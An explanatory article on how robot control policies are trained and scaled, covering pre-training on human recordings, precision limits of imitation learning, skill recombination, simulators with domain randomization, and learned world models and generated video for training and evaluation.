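| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The step from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pre-training on human recordings helps robots, because the two versions of GEN-0 differed only in that pre-training. The step from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. Generalist's dataset had not quite doubled between the two models. If failures followed a power law in dataset size with an exponent of 0.3, that growth would have reduced them from 36% to about 30%, but they fell to 1%. Most of the gain probably came from other changes. Generalist's list of changes includes reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model.

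Generalist also ran these tests itself, on tasks it chose. It says that some tasks did not reach 99%, and that others would need even higher success rates or speeds to be useful. It does not say how many tasks fell short. Each of the three tasks in the table repeats one procedure on similar objects, and doing that reliably for hours is a different achievement from coping with an unfamiliar kitchen.

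### The cost of precision

Most scaling studies test how well a policy performs with new rooms and objects, but factories often want a robot that does one known task very precisely. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations such a task requires as the tolerance tightens. They trained more than 100 policies in a simulator on tasks such as pushing a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance between 4 and 10 mm.

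For each clearance, failures fell with more data along a power law. The exponent, however, shrank as the fit became tighter. At 10 mm it was 0.72, so halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 mm it was 0.19, and halving them took about 38 times as many. The group then fitted a second formula for the number of demonstrations $N$ needed to reach a chosen success rate:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

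Here $P$ is the clearance, $c$ is the tightest clearance the whole system can ever handle, and $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants. As $P$ approaches $c$, the fraction grows without limit, and $N$ grows faster still because the formula gives only its logarithm. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm. Base-2 logarithms make the study's fitted values consistent with one another, and give these approximate requirements:

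| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations, since the group trained on sets of hundreds to a few thousand demonstrations, but they show how quickly simply adding demonstrations becomes impractical. Even 4 mm is loose for industrial assembly, where tolerances are often below a millimetre.

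The value of $c$ depends on the equipment and the demonstrations. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. Changing the demonstrator lowered it to 1.27 mm, even though the new one was less reliable. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that realigned the peg twice at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept just its successes. The direct movements were easier to copy because the policy did not have to choose between realigning again and pushing based on nearly identical images.

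Xu and colleagues' study was limited to simulation and to policies trained from scratch by imitation alone. Pre-training or practice by trial and error might change the curve. Engineers can also get precision without demonstrations by writing an exact model of the robot and the part, as they have done in factories for decades. A policy that brings the peg to the hole and then hands over to a controller based on such a model would avoid the steepest part of the curve.

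### Recombining skills

A robot that could combine old skills in new ways would need much less data than one that has to be trained on each task. Suppose a household robot has to perform 50 actions, such as wiping or opening, on 100 kinds of object. That makes 5,000 combinations, and ten robot designs make 50,000. If every combination needs an hour of recordings, each new design adds 5,000 hours. If the policy can transfer its existing skills, the new design needs only enough data to learn how its body moves. Adding more recordings reduces failures on tasks like those in the dataset, but it doesn't remove the need to record most tasks, as recombination would.

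Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, provides the best evidence so far that this can work. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*π0.7*, 2026) trained the model on recordings from many robots, human video and web data, including attempts that went badly. Each robot recording comes with notes on how fast and how well the robot did the task, and on any mistakes. When they use the model, the developers ask it for high quality and no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, models trained without these notes could get worse as the developers added lower-quality recordings, while models trained with the notes kept improving.

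The most striking test was folding a shirt on an unfamiliar robot. The company had gathered its laundry data mainly on a small, light, two-armed robot, and had none from a pair of heavy industrial arms called UR5e. Guided by generated images of the next step, π0.7 folded shirts successfully with the heavy arms 80% of the time. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced teleoperators to try the same task without practice. The teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time over 30 attempts. π0.7 also changed how it gripped the cloth. Teleoperators of the small robot had usually approached it at an angle, but on the larger arms π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suited their position over the table.

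The comparison is a fair test of transfer, but it does not show that the policy folds as well as a trained operator of that robot. The teleoperators had only three attempts each, and people improve quickly with practice.

Physical Intelligence tested whether its robot could combine skills into a new task by having it put a sweet potato in an air fryer. *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, reports that when told only to load the potato, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but never finished. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* counts this as a failure. The robot did much better when a person gave it instructions one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The developers then trained a second policy on those spoken instructions to take over the person's role. With this policy, the robot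 performed about as well as it had with the person, and nobody had to teleoperate it through the new task.

It is hard to establish whether the task was new. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from an open dataset. The robot's movements in the test looked quite different from those in the recordings. Ai and colleagues concede that, in a dataset so large, they cannot say definitively which tasks are unseen, and that the model may be remixing behavior from elsewhere, but they reply that this is what recombination means. That is a good answer if the concern is the cost of data, since a user doesn't care where the skill came from, but it is weaker for anyone trying to predict how the model will do on a task with no related examples in the dataset.

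Another experiment supports the view that the variety of robot data matters more than the number of hours. The developers trained one model without the most diverse 20% of their robot data and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on unfamiliar short tasks, though both were trained on the same amount of robot data.

Recombination is still unreliable. Ai and colleagues put success at over 90% for many familiar tasks but 60 to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Failures compound in longer jobs, so a five-step job with an 80% success rate at each step and no chance to retry succeeds only 33% of the time. On RoboCasa365, a model from another company, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, showed a similar drop, completing 57.1% of attempts at multi-step tasks it had trained on and 32.1% at new combinations of steps. The best earlier model completed 14.9% at the new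 combinations, so the ability is improving quickly from a low base. Recombination also depends on having the component skills, so a robot that cannot pull a zip will not learn to pack a suitcase by rearranging what it knows.

### Prediction error and shared tests

Researchers disagree about how well prediction error indicates success. *EgoScale* calls it strongly predictive of real-robot performance, and *UniWAM* reports that the two improved together. Xu and colleagues found that prediction error did not reliably track success, and used success rates instead.

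Both findings can be right. When developers change only the amount of data, a lower average error usually means a better policy. But the average gives every moment equal weight, and a peg can miss its hole because of one bad movement among hundreds of good ones. The test also uses moments from a person's recording, so it doesn't measure how a robot's own small errors compound. And many tasks can be done well in several ways. If the demonstrator went around a cup on the left, a policy that goes around on the right scores poorly even if its route is just as good. Generalist found that some models with high prediction error are useful starting points for reinforcement learning, because they keep a range of movements to try.

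Success rates measure what matters, but laboratories rarely test on the same tasks, so Generalist's 99% and Physical Intelligence's 80% cannot be ranked against each other. The choice of tasks can change a score greatly. Xiaomi's model scored 75% on the company's four household jobs and 13.93% on RoboDojo. One of the few direct comparisons is of speed. Generalist timed GEN-1 folding a box in about 12 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's much older π0 had taken about 34 seconds with an identical box. Shared tests such as RoboCasa365 allow broader comparisons, but Xiaomi's published rankings include no Generalist model, and the scores come from simulated robots.

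## Training robots in physics simulators

Robots can also practise in a physics simulator, a program that computes motion and contact from equations written by people. Simulated practice needs no operator and doesn't wear out the robot's parts, and developers can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. However, a policy usually performs worse on a real robot than in the simulator, a loss roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. The gap has become small for walking but is still large for many jobs that people do by hand.

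### How a simulated robot learns to walk

Developers first build a digital copy of the robot, with the mass and shape of each part, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor. They put it in a scene, such as a patch of uneven ground. The simulator then moves time forward in small steps, often of a few thousandths of a second. For a part of mass $m$, one step is roughly

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + v_{\text{new}}\,\Delta t$$

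where $x$ is the part's position, $v$ its velocity, $\Delta t$ the length of the step, and $F$ the total force from gravity, motors, joints and contact.

Contact forces are the hardest of these to compute. When a foot meets the ground, the simulator has to find a force that keeps the foot from passing through the ground. It also adds friction, which resists sliding up to a limit of $\mu N$, where $N$ is the force pressing the surfaces together and $\mu$ measures how well they grip. This simple rule leaves out the way real surfaces flex, stick and wear.

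The policy learns by reinforcement learning, as it would on a real robot, but the simulator tracks the position of every object and can score each attempt automatically. The humanoid robot company Figure described training a walking controller this way in March 2025. According to Understanding AI, a virtual copy of its Figure 02 robot tried to walk millions of times, and Figure said that a few hours of computing produced years of experience. The company then installed the policy on a physical robot, which was also able to walk.

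The same procedure can cover many robots at once. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, generated about 1,000 robot designs with two, four or six legs, and trained a separate policy for each in 4,096 parallel simulations. The training took about five days on 160 graphics processors. It used more than 2 trillion simulation steps, or nearly 1,300 years of walking if each step lasted a fiftieth of a second. The team then trained one policy to imitate the separate ones, and it controlled a commercial quadruped and a commercial humanoid that were not among the designs. When the team reduced the range of motion of one of the quadruped's knees by 20%, the robot walked with a stable limp.

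### Teachers that see the hidden state

A simulator contains facts that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as the exact friction under each foot. Learning to walk without these facts is slow because the policy has to infer the ground's properties while it is still learning to move the robot's legs. Developers therefore often split the job between two policies.

The first policy, the teacher, learns by trial and error with access to the hidden state. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupedal Locomotion via Terrain Transformer* (2022), that state includes a height map of the ground around the robot, the contact forces, and physical values such as friction and mass. The second policy, the student, receives only what the real robot's sensors would provide, and learns to copy the teacher:

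$$\min_{\pi_S}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \pi_S(o_1,\dots,o_t) - \pi_T(o_t, h_t) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the movements that the student and teacher choose, $o_t$ is the sensor reading at moment $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. The student gets a history of readings because a single one reveals little. For example, if a leg keeps sliding further than its motors should have moved it, the ground is probably slippery.

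In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), a student trained this way crossed rough ground while sensing only its own joints and body. According to a later review, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), the method outperformed conventional controllers. But a student can't copy decisions that depend on something it has no way to infer, such as a hole it hasn't stepped in yet. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ZSL-RPPO*, warn that the student's performance can drop significantly on a real robot. They trained a policy with memory directly on limited sensor information, without a teacher.

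### Domain randomization

Nobody knows the friction of every floor a robot will meet, so developers train the policy on many possible values. This method, domain randomization, looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\lambda}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

The symbol $\lambda$ stands for a list of conditions, such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting. For each attempt, the program draws a new list from a distribution $P$. The inner term is the policy's expected total reward under those conditions.

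The best policy on average may not be the best in any particular case. Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to hold a 300-gram mug. Each finger must press with at least $mg/2\mu$, which is about 3 newtons if the coefficient of friction $\mu$ is 0.5 and 5 newtons if it is 0.3. A policy trained only on the higher value might press with 3.5 newtons and drop a slippery mug. A policy trained on both values could press with 5 newtons every time, but this might crush a paper cup. Similarly, a robot trained to walk on ice may shuffle across a dry floor.

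A robot hand built at OpenAI is the classic example of both the benefit of training in simulation and the amount of computation it can take. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's control policy entirely in simulation. They began with one set of conditions based on measurements of the real hand, and a program widened the range of each condition whenever the policy performed well at the edge of that range. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest. Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and added up to about 13,000 simulated years.

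Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, so the policy only had to move the cube. The real hand attempted a difficult sequence of 43 moves ten times, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. It got at least halfway six times and finished twice. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

The team measured the effect of randomization on an easier task, turning a block to a series of positions. A policy trained with ranges people had chosen averaged 42.5 successes in a row in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic widening and the same training time, the real hand averaged 13.3, and much longer training raised this to 32. Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large.

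Randomization also raised the vision network's error in judging the cube's orientation from about 4° to 6.5° in simulation, but cut it from about 129° to 7.8° in the real world. Wider randomization ranges also lengthened training when they were used from the start.

A policy with memory can lose less performance to caution, because it can adjust to the conditions it meets. In simulated trials, the hand took about 1.6 seconds longer to flip the cube the first time than later on. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's memory partway through, the hand slowed down again and then recovered.

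### Why handling objects is harder

Walking is relatively easy to simulate. Much depends on the robot's own body, which its developers can measure, and the robot can correct a small error in one step with the next. The reward is also simple, since even a clumsy attempt can earn points for moving forward.

Robots have to handle objects whose shapes, weights and surfaces nobody has measured. Several fingers may touch an object at once, and a small error in the simulated friction can determine whether it stays put or slips. Soft materials are even harder to simulate than rigid ones. OpenAI's simulated cube could move in 66 independent ways even though all its pieces were rigid, and a towel can bend almost anywhere. Touch is also difficult because the simulator has to compute how a soft fingertip deforms and what signal its sensor would produce.

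Rewards are a separate problem that would remain even in a perfect simulator, because random attempts at a hard task almost never succeed. The hammering experiment in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) also covered three other tasks, and compared three ways of training a simulated hand. The table gives the hours of simulated robot time each method needed to reach 90% success.

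| Task | Reward for success only | Hand-shaped reward | 25 demonstrations, then reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering a nail | never learned | 50 | 6.1 |
| Opening a door | never learned | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Moving a ball | never learned | 98 | 5.8 |
| Turning a pen | 322 | 96 | 3.3 |

A manually shaped reward gives points for partial progress, such as touching the hammer and then lifting it. Writing one takes considerable work, and the resulting policies held the hammer awkwardly. Understanding AI attributes the awkward grip to the simulator's imperfect friction, while Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute it to the reward. Their explanation is more convincing because policies trained with demonstrations moved more naturally in the same simulator. People recorded most of the demonstrations in virtual reality, but those for the pen came from a policy the team had already trained.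 None of these policies ran on a real hand, so the study provides evidence about learning but not about the sim-to-real gap.

### The Allen Institute's test of simulation alone

The strongest recent case for simulation is *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers avoided the reward problem by training the policy to imitate a scripted planner that knew the exact position of every object. The planner chose a grasp, checked that the arm could reach it, and carried out the task. The program discarded failed runs. This produced 5,704 hours of demonstrations in 94,200 simulated environments, with random lighting, textures, friction and camera positions.

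The researchers put the cost at $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, or less than $30,000 for the whole dataset. It Can Think's guess for real robots works out to more than $100 an hour. Each graphics processor produced slightly less than one hour of usable data per hour, so the saving came mainly from not paying for robots and operators rather than from speed.

The policy then moved real objects to requested places, for example putting a banana into a bowl, with no training on real robot data. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts across four rooms. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

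*MolmoB0T* credits the simulated data, but the model's design also mattered. A second policy, which had the same design as the older π0 but was trained on the simulated data, reached 46.5%. It clearly beat π0, which is good evidence that the data helped. But it scored 33 points below the institute's main policy, which had also learned only from simulation, so much of the main policy's lead over π0.5 probably came from its design.

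Doors were harder. A policy trained only to open doors succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation but in just two of nine real attempts, though hardware faults hampered the real trials. The researchers limited the study to rigid objects and to hinged or sliding ones, such as doors and drawers, because simulators model these well. They did not cover fitting pegs into holes, handling cloth, rope or food, or working with liquids or grains.

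### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Developers don't have to choose between the two sources. They can train a policy on both by minimizing a weighted sum of its errors,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{real}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of training examples that come from the simulator. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested this on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, using 20 or 50 real demonstrations of each task.

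| Training data | Average success on real robots |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real, plus simulations made for other purposes | 76.8% |
| Real, plus simulations resembling the task | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

A good part of the gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average still rose from 52% to 80%.

The best value of $\alpha$ was surprisingly high. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup, the robot did best when 99% of the training examples were simulated. That is close to the 98% that shuffling the two sets together would give if the demonstrations were equally long. The policy still needed a little real data, since raising the simulated share to between 99.5% and 99.9% cut success from 95% to 60%.

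These results do not show how many real demonstrations the simulated ones replaced. The 1,000 simulated demonstrations were generated from 10 that people had recorded in the simulator, and the robot also had 20 real ones. It Can Think initially took those 10 to be real and suggested that simulation could reduce the need for real data by a factor of about 100. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much real data simulation can replace. On a drawer-opening task, policies that also practised by trial and error in simulation matched or beat policies that only imitated, even when the imitation-only policies had far more real demonstrations.

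The evidence so far shows no clear decline in the benefit of simulation as real data accumulates. Maddukuri and colleagues increased the real demonstrations from 40 to 400 while keeping 4,000 simulated ones, and the mixture still did better than real data alone. In *SimScale* (2025), a study of automated driving, the gain from adding simulated data was largest with 10,000 real scenarios and stayed high up to 100,000, although the simulated data grew in proportion. Neither result settles whether simulation still helps with the largest robot datasets. The 400 demonstrations used by Maddukuri and colleagues would total only four hours if each lasted 36 seconds, the average in RoboDojo.

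More simulated data does not always help. In *Active Generative Simulation* (2026), using five times as many demonstrations, generated without regard to the robot's weaknesses, changed the number of successes in 20 attempts from two to three for stacking cubes and from three to one for putting a mug in a bin. These numbers are too small to prove harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

How closely the simulation matches reality seems to matter more. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) reports that adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones raised success from 52% to 86%. Matching the simulated world to the real one added 18 points on average, and matching the behavior added 10. Maddukuri and colleagues found that a badly placed simulated camera lowered success on the cup task from 95% to 70%.

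Real data can even be unhelpful if it looks too different from the simulated data. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 55% of its attempts at one task, but it did better when trained on simulation alone. The researchers suspect that the remaining visual differences made the two sets hard to combine.

### Can variety close the gap?

Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the Allen Institute study, told the newsletter Understanding AI that his group was betting on "large amounts of diversity in simulation" to overcome the gap. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, similarly argues that a policy that has learned to adapt to enough simulated worlds and bodies will adapt to the real world. Skild's best example is a quadruped controller trained for 1,000 simulated years, which kept working after engineers sawed the robot's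 legs in half. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic.

Varying a simulator's parameters during training works well when its equations are right but the correct parameter values are uncertain. If the real friction lies within the training range, the policy has already trained on similar values. But changing the friction of a simulated towel will not make it crumple correctly if the equations for cloth are wrong. OpenAI's team partly addressed this problem by adding random disturbances to stand in for effects the simulator left out. The real hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, which it had never done in training. This suggests that a policy can tolerate some missing physics, though a glove changes the contact much less than replacing the rigid cube with a wet cloth would.

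The Allen Institute's own experiments only partly support the argument for variety. Adding environments while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000 hardly changed performance. Adding more kinds of object helped in simulation but not on the real robot, while adding demonstrations helped in both cases. However, the researchers tested only picking up objects, which may need little variety, and even their smallest set of environments contained many different rooms. Among the simulated walking robots, adding designs stopped helping quadrupeds at about 100 but continued to help humanoids, which are harder to balance. Harder handling tasks might also benefit from more variety, but only if a simulator can represent them.

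Even if a simulator's physics were perfect, developers would still have to write a reward or a planner for each kind of task. *MolmoB0T* proposes using simulation for interactions that are easy to simulate, and reserving real data collection for tasks that are hard to simulate or script. The results from mixed training support this aim, which is more modest than replacing real data. For materials whose behavior is hard to describe with equations, some developers are instead trying simulators learned from video.

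## Training robots on generated video and learned world models

A world model learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, often given an action. It does much the same job as a physics simulator, but its developers don't write equations for contact or cloth. If the recordings show enough people folding towels, the model can learn roughly how a towel crumples. However, its predictions can violate the laws of physics. For example, it might predict that a cup will sink through a table, an error that a simulator would avoid even with the wrong friction.

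Robot developers use world models to generate extra training episodes, to plan by predicting the results of possible actions, and to test policies without running a robot. The basic step is usually

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = g(z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

where $z_{\le t}$ stands for what the cameras have shown up to moment $t$, $a_{\le t}$ for the robot's actions so far, and $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ for the predicted next view. To look further ahead, the program feeds the prediction back in as if it were a real observation. Some models predict video frames. Others predict a compressed numerical description of each frame, which takes less computing because the model doesn't have to produce every pixel.

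### DreamGen

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led by NVIDIA turned generated video into robot training data. The team took a video generator trained on internet video and trained it further on 2,884 recordings of a teleoperated humanoid picking things up and putting them down. They then gave it a photograph of a starting scene and a written instruction, such as "water the flowers", and it generated a video of the robot doing the task.

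These videos don't include data on joint movements, so the team trained a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, to infer the movements between two frames. They then trained a policy on the generated frames and inferred movements, as if these were demonstrations.

Most surprisingly, the robot learned new kinds of action. The team generated 50 episodes for each of 14 behaviors missing from the humanoid's recordings, such as opening a laptop or using a vacuum cleaner, and trained the policy on those episodes alone. Its average score on the real robot was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the original recordings. On 13 tasks in rooms where nobody had recorded the robot, the score rose from 0 to 28.5%. The scores include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in a pouring task. The result took thousands of recordings of one kind of task, although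 Li's blog post *Robotics has a scaling law* describes it as 22 behaviors from one demonstration.

Jang and colleagues also added generated episodes to small sets of real demonstrations and compared the results with those from using more real demonstrations. The table gives average scores on real robots for policies based on NVIDIA's GR00T N1 model.

| Robot | Few real demonstrations | Few real, plus generated | 4 to 10 times as many real |
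|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 21% | 46% | 38% |

On the first two robots, the generated episodes gave less than half the gain that the extra real demonstrations did. The SO-100 result is better mainly because of one task, tic-tac-toe.

The team measured the effect of the number of generated episodes only in simulation, on 24 kitchen tasks. Each doubling of that number raised the success rate by about the same small number of percentage points. A generated episode helped much less than one of the benchmark's own demonstrations. Starting from 2,400 of those demonstrations, adding 240,000 generated episodes raised average success from 32.1% to 39.9%, while adding 4,800 more demonstrations instead raised it to 49.6%. Generated data saves people's time, but this set took 54 hours to produce on 1,500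 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per episode.

### Planning with a world model

A robot can also use a world model while it works, by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the best one. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system from Meta that does this. Its developers first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video. They then froze that network and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the position of its gripper in each frame. The recordings included failures and had no task labels.

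To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert \hat{z}_T(a_{1:T}) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

which is the total difference between the predicted description of the scene after $T$ actions and the description of the photograph. It samples 800 candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones around them, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

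In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the robot picked up a cup and moved it to the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. But the robot needed two extra photographs of intermediate steps, and with only one photograph it grasped the box just 25% of the time. Planning took 16 seconds per action, or nearly five minutes for a sequence of 18 actions. The developers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

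Sixty-two hours is tiny compared with the datasets that companies are collecting for policies. In October 2026 Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, reported what happens with about 100 times as much robot data and much larger predictors. They combined 23 public datasets, with 6,692 hours of robot actions, and trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. Because they kept the data fixed, the study shows the value of more computing but not of more demonstrations. The prediction error followed

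$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training, $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants, and $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. A curve fitted to the smaller models accurately predicted the error of the two largest.

Planning also improved with scale. In simulation, models could move the arm to a target after about $10^{20}$ training operations, but could push an object towards a target only after about $10^{22}$. Longer plans improved reliably only after the team trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. On a real arm, given a single photograph of the goal, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up and placing. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks, though it followed written instructions and had received extra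 training on that type of robot.

Zholus and colleagues acknowledge that their models are already close to the limit of what they can learn from the data, so further progress will probably require more varied recordings as well as larger models. Better training can lower the limit somewhat, since ten-step training also reduced $E$. Even so, the method began with 62 hours of robot data and now appears to be short of data with over 6,000 hours.

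### Predicting video and action together

V-JEPA 2-AC has to search for its actions. A world action model instead predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together, which amounts to splitting the problem in two:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{video}, \text{past})$$

Internet video can teach the first part, and robot data is needed mainly for the second. Dyna Robotics trained a model of this type on over a million hours of video.

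*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for the approach. The researchers trained NVIDIA's DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that started as a video generator, on about 500 hours of varied teleoperation. They compared it with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements without predicting video. With new objects in new places, DreamZero completed an average of 62.2% of the steps in tasks it had trained on and 39.5% in ten tasks it had not, such as untying shoelaces. The best of the other models reached 27.4% and 16.3%, although it had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data.

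Versions of those models without the earlier robot data scored close to zero. They had started from models of text and still images, so the comparison suggests that models learn something about movement from video that they don't learn from still images. A 5-billion-parameter version of the video model did worse, so model size also mattered.

These results look better than they are because they count partial progress. On a second type of robot, DreamZero fully completed only 22.5% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, while the two models it was compared with completed 12.5% and 7.5%. Its lead also shrank when it had plenty of data for a particular job. After training on 33 hours of shirt folding or 40 hours of table clearing, it did about as well as the best alternative. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) also warns that carelessly adding movements to a video model can badly damage the model's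 ability to generalize.

### How predictions fail

Long predictions go wrong because each one builds on the last. Suppose that every step adds an error of $\delta$ to an object's position and multiplies the existing error by $\lambda$. After $n$ steps the error is

$$e_n = \delta\,\frac{\lambda^n - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

With $\delta$ = 1 mm and $\lambda$ = 1.1, the error is 16 mm after ten steps and about 1.2 metres after fifty. Real models fail less smoothly. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several video models for 40 seconds and found that the viewpoint drifted and objects turned into other things. *ProWorld* (2026) shows objects disappearing and grasps landing in the wrong place after about 20 seconds.

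DreamZero mostly avoids this problem by replacing its predicted frames with real camera images after each set of movements, which clears the accumulated error. But developers generating training data or testing a policy without a robot have no real images to substitute. Even with these replacements, most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the robot then followed. Jang and colleagues likewise traced most of DreamGen's problems to the generated videos rather than the inferred movements.

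World models also tend to predict success when a robot would fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed a robot completing its task after it had missed the object. One likely reason is that training demonstrations mostly show successes, so the models have few examples of what happens after a bad grasp.

Video's lack of force and touch information is also a problem here. As Li points out, a generated hand can appear to hold a mug securely with a grip that would slip in reality. Developers can add touch sensors, as in *Physical Canvas* (2026), which describes a world model that predicts touch as well as vision, but this requires recording touch data.

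### Testing policies without a robot

Comparing policies on real robots is slow. Ma and colleagues cite one project that used 100 hours of human labor to run 2,500 trials. Researchers can instead test a policy in a world model. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses them to choose its next action. A person or another model then judges whether the final video shows success.

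Researchers usually measure accuracy by the correlation between success rates in the world model and in reality, where 1 means that the points lie on a straight line. *ProWorld* reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, while two other world models reached 0.33 and 0.67. A high correlation doesn't mean that the scores are right. *ProWorld*'s fitted line is

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.5$$

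in percentage points, so a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 19% of the time. Before its developers added recordings of failures to the training data, the figure would have been 26%.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but on a relatively easy test. Its world model received each policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policies never had to react to generated images. A policy normally chooses later actions after seeing the results of earlier ones, so a complete sequence usually has to come from a trial that someone has already run.

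The bias also varies between models. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found tasks slightly easier in its model than in reality, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same in both models it compared. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that world models tended to underestimate policies until the developers trained one further on real data from the tasks, which raised its correlation to 0.87. Developers therefore cannot correct the scores by a fixed amount, and need some real trials to measure the error.

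Judging a world model by its videos is also hard. Ma and colleagues compared automatic measures of video quality with people's judgments of whether each video matched the real outcome. Models that scored well on keeping the background steady tended to do worse in those judgments, because a video in which nothing moves scores well on that measure.

World models can already separate strong policies from weak ones on familiar tasks. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 97% of the time is much harder, because errors of several percentage points in the estimated success rates would hide the difference.

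### Can generated data contain anything new?

A general argument suggests that generated data can't replace real data. Let $W$ be the facts about the world that a robot needs, $D$ the recordings used to train the world model, $A$ the assumptions built into its design, and $S$ the generated data. If $S$ depends only on $D$, $A$ and random numbers, then information theory guarantees that

$$I(W; S) \le I(W; D, A)$$

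where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Generating a million more videos does not change the right-hand side. If no recording shows how a new kind of packaging tears, and the model's assumptions don't imply it, the model can only guess.

The inequality is correct, but it still allows generated video to give a robot knowledge that its own recordings lack, because $D$ includes both those recordings and the internet video that trained the original generator. DreamGen's humanoid had no recordings of itself watering flowers, but internet video shows many people doing so, and the generated episodes transferred some of that knowledge to the robot.

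Ma and colleagues offer more direct but weaker evidence. Adding internet and physics videos to their robot data raised a world model's average quality score from 0.565 to 0.614. But the whole gain came from a measure of image stability that their analysis had found misleading. The average of the other six measures fell from 0.619 to 0.612.

The inequality also does not determine whether a policy can use the information. DreamGen's episodes include the movements that internet video lacks, so a policy can imitate them. Similarly, a multiplication table contains nothing beyond the rules of arithmetic, but it is quicker to use than the rules themselves.

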